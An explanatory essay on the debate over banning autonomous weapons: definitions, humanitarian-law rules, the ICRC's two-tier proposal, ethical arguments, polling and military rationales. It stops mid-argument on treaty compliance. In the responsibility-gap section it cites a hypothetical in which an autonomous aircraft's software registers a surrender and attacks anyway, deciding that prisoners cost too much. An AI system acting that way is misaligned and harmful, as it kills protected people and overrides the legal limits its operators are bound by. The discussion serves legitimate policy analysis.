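# Why advocates and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons mean different things by human control

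## What is an autonomous weapon, and what do the two sides want?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used simple versions since the 1970s to shoot down incoming missiles. Land mines, which are much older, also fit the definition. Newer designs can search for more kinds of targets in more kinds of places, and governments have been meeting at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether such weapons need their own law. Advocates of a ban want new binding law that prohibits some or all of these weapons, while opponents reject such prohibitions. Both sides say that humans must stay in control of the use of force, but they disagree about what that requires.

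### What counts as autonomous

A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does, not how it looks or how intelligent it is. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how such a weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio signals. It strikes when the readings match a target profile, the set of sensed conditions under which it will apply force. A profile for a tank might combine an outline, an infrared signature and a speed. The user does not choose the particular tank, and probably won't know in advance which one the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

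An autonomous weapon does not require artificial intelligence. A mine is the simplest kind of autonomous weapon, and its target profile is anything heavy enough to set it off.

The United States, which opposes a treaty, uses almost the same definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets American policy, covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", but excludes mines. Human Rights Watch (2023), a leading campaigner for a treaty, noted that the department had kept its 2012 wording and only dropped the word "human" before "operator". This change means little because the directive defines an operator as a person. The two sides therefore mostly agree on which weapons they are arguing about, although diplomats still dispute the exact legal characterisation.

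A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a pilot watching a video feed picks the target and fires, even though the drone may navigate and hold its altitude by itself. Software that only recommends targets is also excluded. It might search surveillance footage and suggest buildings to an officer, who then orders a strike with a separate weapon. The ICRC treats these "decision support systems" as a separate subject. The distinction is formal and slightly uncomfortable, because an officer who approves forty suggestions in an hour without reading them has still not used an autonomous weapon.

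### Three weapons near the line

One example of an autonomous weapon is a warship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx. Its radar tracks an approaching object, and in automatic mode the gun fires if the track matches the profile of an incoming missile. The crew uses this mode because a missile may leave too few seconds for a person to find it and aim. Somebody watches and can stop the firing, but nobody approves each shot, so the gun is still autonomous, and the ICRC classifies it as an autonomous weapon.

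A loitering munition that seeks radars operates over a longer period. It circles over an area until it detects the emissions of an enemy radar, then dives on the source. Whoever launched it knows the area and the kind of target, but not which radar it will find, or whether it will find any. This is also an autonomous weapon, although other loitering munitions are not, because they send video to an operator who chooses what to hit.

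The hardest case to classify is a drone that keeps tracking a target after losing its link to the pilot. The pilot finds a tank on the video feed and marks it. Jamming then cuts the connection, and the drone guides itself into the tank. The ICRC does not consider locking on to a pre-defined target enough to make a weapon autonomous. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target.

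Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack a tank, and the tank disappears behind a barn. The drone is still semi-autonomous if it breaks off the attack, but if it looks for another tank, it has started selecting targets. The first American directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not engage anything an authorised operator had not already selected. An operator may select a group as well as a single target, but under the 2023 definitions the group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model. A software update could therefore turn a semi-autonomous aircraft into an autonomous one with no visible change.

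### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report set out three labels. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only when a person tells it to. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks with no human action.

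Under this scheme, the lock-on drone has a human in the loop because the pilot chose the tank. The ship's gun has a human on the loop. The radar-seeking munition leaves its user out of the loop, unless it carries a link that lets someone call it off.

The labels describe whether a person acts at one moment in the process, but leave out what that person knows, how much time they have, and what limits someone else set earlier. The pilot cannot stop the drone once the link is lost, even if the tank's crew surrenders. The sailor can stop the gun, but may have only a few seconds to notice a problem. The user of the munition is supposedly out of the loop, but may have settled most of what matters beforehand by confining it to an empty stretch of desert for twenty minutes.

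*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work by the UN's disarmament research institute, gives a more general reason to distrust the labels. Autonomy comes in degrees, and human involvement is spread among people including political leaders, developers, commanders and operators, often starting long before an attack. Whether early involvement can make up for a lack of it later is a separate question. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education site Grounded Curiosity, takes the stricter view that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control during use.

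### The rules that the dispute turns on

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. The states in the UN talks reaffirmed this in 2019. Most of the argument is about five IHL rules.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. If enemy soldiers have taken over utility trucks, a weapon set to strike trucks of that shape may also strike trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The principle also protects wounded or surrendering soldiers.

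Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander can lawfully destroy a radar in an empty field, but may have to leave the same radar alone if the enemy moves it beside a crowded school.

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing suitable means and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If a full bus drives onto a bridge that a crew is about to bomb, and the harm would now be excessive, the crew must do what it can to suspend the attack.

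The legal review of new weapons happens much earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that a state must review a drone again if machine learning changes how it picks its targets. The United States never ratified the protocol but requires its own legal reviews. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed senior officials to request a waiver of the other approval requirements in cases of urgent military need, but never of the legal review.

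Finally, the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. A critic could invoke it even against a machine that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, by arguing that a sensor reading is not a decent basis for killing the soldier either. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises an ICRC meeting on whether humanity and public conscience could allow autonomous weapons powers of life and death. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause can prohibit by itself, so people tend to use it to support other arguments more than to replace them.

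Distinction, proportionality and precautions all require judgements about particular circumstances, which can change. A gunner who fires at a truck in plain view judges and attacks at almost the same time. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge at activation, about anything that may later match its target profile. The ICRC concludes that this user must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That seems manageable for the ship's gun on the open sea, but much harder for a weapon that targets people, because their legal status can change within seconds.

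### Three positions, usually reported as two

A total ban would prohibit autonomous weapons as a class. Taken literally, under the functional definition above, it would outlaw the ship's gun, which is a large part of the difficulty with such a ban. Some states in the UN talks have therefore tried to define a narrower class of "fully autonomous" weapons to ban, but not partly autonomous ones. Spazian and colleagues report that many participants recognized how hard it would be to draw and apply such a sharp line.

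The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC's version would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons designed or used to target humans. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. They could operate only where civilians are absent, and only within limits on duration, area and number of strikes. A human must be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, or else it must disable itself. The ship's gun would remain lawful, and so would the radar-seeking munition if its user kept it away from civilians and within the other limits. The treaty would not cover the lock-on drone as long as it did not search for a second tank.

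Most of the campaigners and states now called "pro-ban" hold the two-tier position, so a headline about a ban on killer robots is nearly always about a partial ban. Human Rights Watch asks for a treaty that "prohibits and regulates" autonomous weapons. The Stop Killer Robots coalition began by demanding a total ban, but its *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* describes the ICRC's combination of prohibitions and regulations as a significant step. In 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiating a treaty to prohibit or restrict these weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

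The size of this camp depends on what counts as support. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's October 2026 call to negotiate an instrument. Khaama Press reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules within a relatively short time. Neither figure measures how many governments accept every item on the ICRC's list.

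Those who want no new law hold that existing international humanitarian law is adequate if states apply it properly. In 2023, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* named ten states that had consistently resisted negotiating a binding instrument: the United States, Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Their reasons differ. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German magazine report on the talks of December 2021, described Russia as unwilling to accept limits in advance, while the American delegation preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what the law already requires.

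A government can reject a treaty and still set rules for its own weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some weapons, including operator-supervised ones that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks and target objects rather than people. The ship's gun described earlier falls under this exemption.

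### How the question reached the UN, and why one state can block an answer

The debate took its present form in 2012. That year Human Rights Watch published the report with the loop labels and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and on 21 November the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place each year from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reporting on a meeting of March 2016, noted broad agreement among government experts that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control must remain, but less clarity about what those adjectives meant.

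The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. It has separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and could add one on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. In December 2021 resistance from Russia, the United States and others kept the parties from agreeing on restrictions, and the conference sent the subject back to the experts. The Swiss delegation complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule to block change. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that in November 2026 some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the experts' new mandate, and that the conference settled on "develop". The consensus rule gives drafters good reason to look for words that rival governments can interpret differently.

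One argument for the CCW's consensus rule is that a treaty the major military powers refuse to join leaves the weapons with the countries best able to build them. But states have bypassed the CCW before. After judging its 1996 rules on mines too weak, a large majority of states agreed a separate treaty in 1997 that banned anti-personnel mines. Several military powers did not join, but the number of mine victims still fell steeply, according to the ICRC. Anews reported that Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, as a possible forum if states fail to agree in the CCW.

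## Why do advocates want autonomous weapons banned?

Advocates of a ban rely on four main arguments: machines cannot make the judgements that the law of war requires, nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's crimes, letting a machine pick people to kill violates their dignity, and cheap autonomous weapons would spread and make killing easier. Only the argument about judgement would fail if the technology became good enough. Better machines would not weaken the dignity argument, and they would probably make the problems of responsibility and spread worse.

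### Can a machine make the judgements that the law requires?

The roboticist Noel Sharkey and Human Rights Watch both argued in 2012 that international humanitarian law permits an attack only if someone has judged distinction and proportionality in the actual circumstances, and that machines cannot make such judgements. If both claims are true, an autonomous weapon cannot attack lawfully unless a person has already made those judgements. Sri Lanka's delegation took this view at the UN talks in September 2020. According to Human Rights Watch, the delegation said that a human mind can weigh these matters in a specific conflict and that nobody should expect a machine to replicate this.

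In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) described what an autonomous weapon must do to identify legitimate targets. A weapon that targets armed men must not mistake a folded umbrella for a rifle. It must also recognise unarmed people, including children, because it cannot limit civilian harm without knowing who is near the target. It needs to understand context, because in some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. It must also notice when an enemy soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

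Proportionality is harder still, because the civilian harm an attack may lawfully risk depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether another method would do less damage, and what would happen if the attacker waited. Suppose ten civilians live beside a bridge. Destroying it might be excessive today but lawful tomorrow, when an armoured division is due to cross, even though a sensor pointed at the bridge would detect the same thing on both days.

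One objection is that sensors and software improve. Machine vision has improved a lot since 2016, so the umbrella is probably now the weakest of these examples. Sparrow himself thought that critics had overstated their case. He accepted that machines might reliably identify warships, aircraft, tanks and self-propelled artillery inside a defined area, perhaps more reliably than people do, and concluded that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. He remained doubtful about attacks on infantry or on insurgents in cities. Confining the weapon to a small area also does little to help it recognise a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight.

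Some opponents add that a machine only has to do better than soldiers, who often do badly. Sparrow replied that this is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by pointing out that his comrades kill three. Doing better than soldiers is enough only if the number of deaths is all that matters. Sparrow's reply is convincing about negligence, but less so about honest error. International humanitarian law requires feasible precautions, not perfection, and a commander who can choose the weapon that will kill fewer civilians seems to have a good reason to choose it.

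The argument from judgement therefore supports a ban only where machines perform badly, and only for as long as they do. It is a strong argument against a weapon that seeks out people in a town, but a weak one against a weapon that seeks out warships at sea.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes a wrongful death and no human can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, built the best-known argument about it on an imaginary case. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody gave a confused order. The aircraft's software registered the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked whom we should try instead, and argued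 as follows:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for this attack if they warned the military of the risk, or if the machine learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because the order to launch influenced the machine's choice of target but did not determine it.
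4. The machine cannot, because it does not suffer, and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such machines in war.

Sparrow based the first premise on respect. He held that the least we owe an enemy is that someone takes responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that otherwise we treat him like vermin. He also held that the enemy's family is entitled to learn who decided and why. Responsibility matters in practice too, because a court can't prosecute war crimes if it can't identify anyone who committed them.

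Sparrow compared the machine to a child soldier to show how a gap in responsibility could arise. A child makes real decisions, so the adult who sent him into battle does not fully control what he does. Yet the child does not understand right and wrong well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thought sophisticated weapons would also be something between a tool and a responsible agent.

Armed forces can reply that the commander is to blame. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the results. Sparrow agreed that this is fair for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, and said that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of this kind. He objected to blaming commanders for the actions of machines that really choose their own targets. Punishing an officer for a choice she did not control would be unjust to her,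 even though it would protect the enemy's right to an answer.

The responsibility-gap argument therefore depends largely on whether software ever chooses in this sense. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal as Sparrow's, contends that the argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. By 2016, Sparrow himself had made some concessions. He suspected that the argument relied on a demanding idea of autonomy, and thought that at least some of the weapons then under development would have no agency at all.

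A simpler answer is that the officer was at fault for launching the weapon. If she could not know what it would do around surrendering soldiers, sending it near them was reckless, and a court can try her for that. This probably covers many real cases, but not one where the weapon had passed every test and worked properly for years before it bombed the column. In that case nobody was reckless, even though the soldiers died unlawfully.

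There are two other proposals for filling the rest of the gap. One is that the state should pay. States are already liable for violations by their armed forces, and a government could compensate the families without proving that any individual was at fault. Compensation would be worth having, but it would not meet the requirement in Sparrow's first premise for a person who made the decision and can explain it. The other proposal is that someone senior could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. A minister who volunteers has less cause to complain of unfairness than an officer who was only following orders. Still, it seems more symbolic than just to punish him for a particular massacre that he neither ordered nor foresaw.

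Improving the technology would not help, because a machine that makes more of the decisions leaves less for any human to control. The gap would close only if machines could suffer, so that punishing them made sense. But Sparrow noted that such machines would matter morally, and sending them to be destroyed would be as bad as sending soldiers to die, which the robots were supposed to prevent.

He thought the most obvious remedy, requiring a human to approve each attack, would work for a while. But he expected military pressure to remove the human, because battles were getting faster and enemies could jam the radio link. He also doubted that approval alone would be enough. A fighter pilot may fire at an icon because a computer has labelled it hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame, despite having made the final decision.

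### Death by algorithm

The philosopher Peter Asaro, in 2012, and Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, in 2013, were among those who objected to giving machines the power of life and death at all. On this view the wrong lies in how the machine selects its victim, so it remains even if the victim is a legitimate target. Sparrow worked out one version from an essay on the morality of war by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In outline:

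1. Even in war, we must treat our enemies as persons.
2. To kill someone while treating him as a person, a human being has to decide to kill him because of something about him, such as the fact that he is fighting.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, no human being makes that decision.
4. Killing people with autonomous weapons is therefore disrespectful, even if every victim was a lawful target.

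None of these premises depends on accuracy, so better technology cannot refute them. Sri Lanka's delegation made the same point in 2020, when it said the real issue was whether it is appropriate to leave life and death to a machine, however precise the targeting. Human Rights Watch counted at least 13 states that objected during the talks to the use of autonomous weapons against people.

Critics answer that accepted weapons are no more respectful. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away doesn't know who is there. A mine kills whoever steps on it. A missile kills its victim in the same way whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's paper of the same name, argues that the line between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory and so cannot make a moral difference.

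Sparrow had already conceded much of this. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills, and the officer can respect those people without knowing who they are. He pointed out that the comparison can also count against mines and long-range weapons, since many people are uneasy about those too. That unease is significant, given that most states went on to ban anti-personnel mines.

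Sparrow's main reply was that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation can vary between societies, but the duty to respect the dead varies much less. Sparrow argued that, similarly, if people widely see killing by robot as treating a human being like vermin, an army that does it expresses contempt, whatever its officers feel. As evidence, he cited a survey that had found strong hostility to the idea.

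This saves the argument but makes it depend on public opinion. A convention can weaken, and people who see autonomous weapons used every week may stop finding them contemptuous. An advocate who thinks death by algorithm would be wrong even if everyone were used to it has to defend the second premise directly, and the cruise missile is still a serious problem for that premise.

### Would cheap autonomous weapons lead to more killing?

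A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, and a long-range one also needs a satellite link. Sparrow noted that the shortage of bandwidth limits how many such aircraft a force can operate at once, and that few countries have the necessary satellites or allies who will share them. Autonomy removes the need for both the pilot and the link. The computer scientist Stuart Russell concludes from this that small autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. Attacking a city with ten thousand piloted drones would require thousands of willing pilots, while an attacker using autonomous drones would need only the money to buy them.

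Advocates usually add that governments are more willing to use force when none of their own soldiers will die. If autonomous weapons make large attacks both cheap and politically easy, there will be more attacks. Advocates conclude that states should prohibit the weapons before a mass market develops. Improving the technology strengthens this argument, because a cheaper and more effective weapon will attract more buyers.

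The concern about coffins applies to drones as a whole, not just autonomous ones. Remotely piloted drones protect their crews just as well, and Sparrow, who accepts that robotic weapons make war more likely, says that the concern applies to long-distance fighting in general. The concern about numbers is specific to autonomy, because needing a human pilot for each aircraft limits the size of an attack.

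A ban might keep some autonomous weapons from terrorists even though they wouldn't obey it, because they generally use weapons that somebody else made. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns, from experience with other weapons, that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed to attack people. A ban could not stop a small group from building a few of these weapons in a workshop, but it might stop factories from producing them by the hundred thousand. That is less certain than it was for mines, because so many of the parts are ordinary drones and software.

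Both sides in the wider debate cite the prospect of an arms race. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that once one country could field weapons that work without human oversight, every other country would have a powerful incentive to do the same. Advocates see this as a reason to agree on a treaty early, but it also gives a defence ministry that doubts its rivals' good faith a reason to field such weapons first. The time for acting early is running out. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons are already reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine.

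### Does public conscience support a ban?

Public opinion matters to advocates because the Martens clause refers to the dictates of public conscience, and because Sparrow's version of the dignity argument depends on widely shared revulsion. Campaigners have long cited polls, including a December 2018 Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which found that 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war.

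A newer survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), gives a more complicated picture. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026, using quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were not lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. Two helped humans choose targets or plan attacks. The last was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

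That system came last in all nine countries. People clearly distinguish between AI that assists soldiers and AI that kills by itself. But the system's average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom.

The same respondents also rated their agreement with the statement that machines should never be allowed to decide about life and death without human control. The averages on both questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

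| Country | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control | The autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

These answers seem inconsistent. In Spain, for instance, people agreed strongly with the principle but leaned towards accepting a machine that appears to break it. The wording may explain some of this. The item described a defensive system and "enemy units", which could mean tanks as easily as people, and Jungherr and colleagues expect more resistance to an offensive weapon. Many respondents may also think an army keeps control of a weapon by deciding to switch it on. If so, they agree with the advocates' slogan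 but understand it more as opponents do.

The averages may also overstate acceptance, because they leave out people who felt unable to judge. People with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents chose "cannot assess" or an equivalent for the military uses as a whole, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The sample also excludes Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons or the wars that produce them.

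Jungherr and colleagues also found that moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no connection with support for the six military uses taken as a group. It was associated with lower support for the autonomous defence system, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support about four times as strongly. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, and a survey taken at one time can't show what causes what.

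The survey gives advocates evidence that autonomous killing troubles people more than other military uses of AI, but much less evidence of the general revulsion that Sparrow's argument needs. Both sides could fairly cite the table, with campaigners using the left-hand column and governments opposed to a ban using the right.

### From a total ban to two tiers

By 2020 some 30 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which was also the original demand of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The proposal that Human Rights Watch set out in 2021, together with the campaign and the Harvard clinic, combines a general duty with two prohibitions. The duty is to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, by which advocates mean that a human must understand and be able to limit what the weapon does. The first prohibition covers any weapon that by its nature selects and attacks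 targets without such control, for example because machine learning makes its effects unpredictable or impossible to explain. The second covers any weapon whose target profile represents people, whether by weight, heat, sound or other data. Other autonomous weapons would be legal, but states would have to ensure that humans kept meaningful control of them.

Campaigners gave up less than this suggests. Human Rights Watch points out that requiring meaningful human control has effectively the same result as banning weapons that lack it, so the "fully autonomous" weapon of the early campaign would still be banned under another description. The new structure makes it easier to set rules for other weapons, such as the ship's defence gun.

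The change also fits the arguments better. The argument from judgement is weak for weapons that attack warships in open water, the dignity argument applies only to people, and Sparrow never thought that simple automatic weapons created a responsibility gap. None of these arguments supports a ban on every weapon that selects its own target. Diplomacy probably mattered as well, because the campaign's allies no longer wanted a total ban. At the September 2020 talks, the states that favoured new law generally asked for a combination of prohibitions and regulations, and the Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement both proposed a treaty of that kind.

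The two-tier demand has been stable since then, and Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly repeated it in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support some kind of binding instrument. It insists that the instrument prohibit anti-personnel systems, which the expert group's text did not do. It also worries that talks about compliance with existing law have drawn attention away from the broader importance of human control. A weapon could comply with every rule of IHL and still kill people in a way the campaign considers unacceptable.

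### Why the ICRC would protect people but not tanks

The ICRC reached a similar position but relied more on legal arguments. When it first recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, in 2021, it cited ethical concerns for humanity and the need to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. In its December 2025 position paper, the ICRC wrote that it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of legal violations. A machine that keeps attacking soldiers after they surrender could violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

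In August 2026 the ICRC added two reasons to this one. The first is that police and other security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. The second is that once the weapons exist, states, armed groups and criminals may acquire or adapt them to commit abuses. None of the three reasons depends on the idea that death by algorithm is undignified, so a government can accept the ban without deciding what dignity requires.

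The ICRC's draft prohibition would apply to any autonomous weapon designed or used so that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers it. That wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The draft also covers any autonomous weapon whose target profile otherwise represents people, including a drone that searches for the outline of a man with a rifle.

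The ICRC has a similar reason for restricting the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature. Under IHL, other objects can also become lawful targets. A school becomes one if soldiers use it as a headquarters, and a hill may become one because of its location. But the status of these targets can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian service. An autonomous weapon activated while troops are using the bus may strike after they have left. A tank or a warship is much less likely to become civilian in that time. An earlier draft of the expert group's text included this restriction, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

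The rule would not prevent every error, since a weapon could still attack the tank in the playground, which looks like any other tank. It would also forbid some attacks that are lawful today, such as sending an autonomous weapon after civilian trucks that an army has loaded with ammunition. People would still die in autonomous attacks, because tanks and warships have crews. These deaths are acceptable under the ICRC's legal reasoning, because the crew of a tank in battle are usually lawful targets and their vehicle makes them easy to identify. They are harder to reconcile with the dignity argument. The crew die because a sensor reading matched a profile, and it is not obvious why that should be less of an affront to them than to a soldier on foot.

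## Why do opponents reject a ban?

Opponents of a ban give both military and humanitarian reasons. They argue that autonomous weapons react faster than people, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and let a few soldiers operate many weapons. They also argue that these weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Governments often present both kinds of reasons together, and many add that existing law already forbids whatever should be forbidden.

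Military and humanitarian reasons sometimes coincide. A bomb that hits a bridge instead of the houses beside it is better for both the attacker and the people in the houses. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks, calls this "a convergence between military effectiveness and humanitarian protection". But the two can also conflict. A drone that hovers for two minutes to check whether a man is armed protects farmers, but it also gives soldiers two minutes to escape or shoot. The two kinds of reason also need different evidence, since a general who wants faster weapons does not have to show that they spare civilians.

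### Speed

Suppose a warship's radar detects ten missiles 25 kilometres away, all flying towards the ship at one kilometre per second. They will arrive in 25 seconds. If an operator needs five seconds to decide whether to fire at each one, the operator can finish only four decisions before the missiles hit. At least six will get through, even if every interceptor destroys its target instantly.

Dividing the detection distance by the missiles' speed gives the time before impact. Dividing that by the time per decision gives the number of decisions an operator can complete, which here is 25 ÷ 1 ÷ 5, or five. If the missiles flew twice as fast, the operator could complete only two.

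If three operators divided the missiles between them, they would finish approving the shots in 20 seconds, which leaves very little time for the interceptors to fly. A better radar might help, but a missile that flies low over the sea stays below the horizon until it is close. The most practical solution is to make one decision about the whole group, such as to shoot down everything arriving from the north-east. The crew does roughly this when it switches the ship's gun to automatic mode. The example therefore proves that a person cannot approve each shot, but a person can still decide whether to fire on the group.

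This is a very strong argument against a total ban but a weak one against the two-tier approach, which would keep the ship's gun legal. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed a stricter treaty than the ICRC's. It would require human control of every attack by an uncrewed weapon, but even this treaty would exempt close-in defence systems.

Opponents therefore need to show that speed matters beyond missile defence, and it probably does. Altmann considers reaction time the strongest military motive for autonomy. A remote operator may lose seconds to the communication link and minutes to thinking. This delay hardly matters against a much weaker enemy, but against an equal one it can mean losing the target, or losing the drone before it fires. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency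 in which an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, with manoeuvres too fast and precise for a human to counter. However, there is no doubt about who the enemy is in a duel between two aircraft, whereas over a town a person spends much of the time before firing working that out.

### Jamming

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. When the link fails, the drone can fly home, circle until the link returns, or finish attacking a target that the pilot has already chosen. It can also look for a target itself, and only this makes it an autonomous weapon.

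The other options are good enough for a fixed target such as a bridge, which someone can choose before launch, but not for a rocket launcher that moves every half hour. If jamming starts before the pilot has found the launcher, a drone that cannot search on its own cannot complete its mission. Grey and Segerie list resistance to jamming among the main reasons armed forces want more autonomy, and commanders in Ukraine have asked for more autonomy.

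Jamming also removes a safeguard, because nobody can call the drone back if a bus full of refugees stops beside the launcher. The 2012 American policy required measures to ensure that a weapon finishes its attack within the time its commander intended, and otherwise stops or seeks further input from an operator. A jammed weapon can't contact an operator, so it has to stop. Limits on area and duration set before launch would still work. The case for autonomy under jamming is therefore strongest where those limits are tight and no civilians are present, and a two-tier treaty would already allow much of that use.

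### Numbers

If every drone needs its own operator, 500 operators can fly only 500 drones, but they can use 10,000 if each supervises twenty drones that find their own targets. The American Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones by 2025 at a fraction of the cost of traditional aircraft, according to Grey and Segerie. Large numbers of cheap drones are especially attractive to a small country that faces a large army.

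Stuart Russell's warning about weapons of mass destruction and the military case against a ban both start from the fact that needing human operators limits how many weapons a force can use. Advocates think this limit protects everyone, while a defence ministry that is short of soldiers sees it as a weakness. The ministry can add that defenders also need large numbers of weapons, since the best answer to ten thousand cheap attack drones may be ten thousand cheap interceptors. That seems right, but it supports autonomous interceptors, not autonomous weapons that target people.

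Large numbers also reduce the attention an operator can give each drone. If each of the twenty drones reports a possible target once a minute, their operator has three seconds for each report. That is less time than the sailor had in the missile example, and the time pressure comes from the number of drones rather than from an incoming missile.

### Would rivals obey a ban?

Most of these advantages matter only relative to an enemy's weapons. A government might prefer a world without autonomous weapons and still oppose a ban because it expects its rivals to cheat. Supporters of a ban recognise this problem. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) observed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that limits on weapons always raise the concern that a violator may gain an advantage in war.

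Breaking a ban pays if:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

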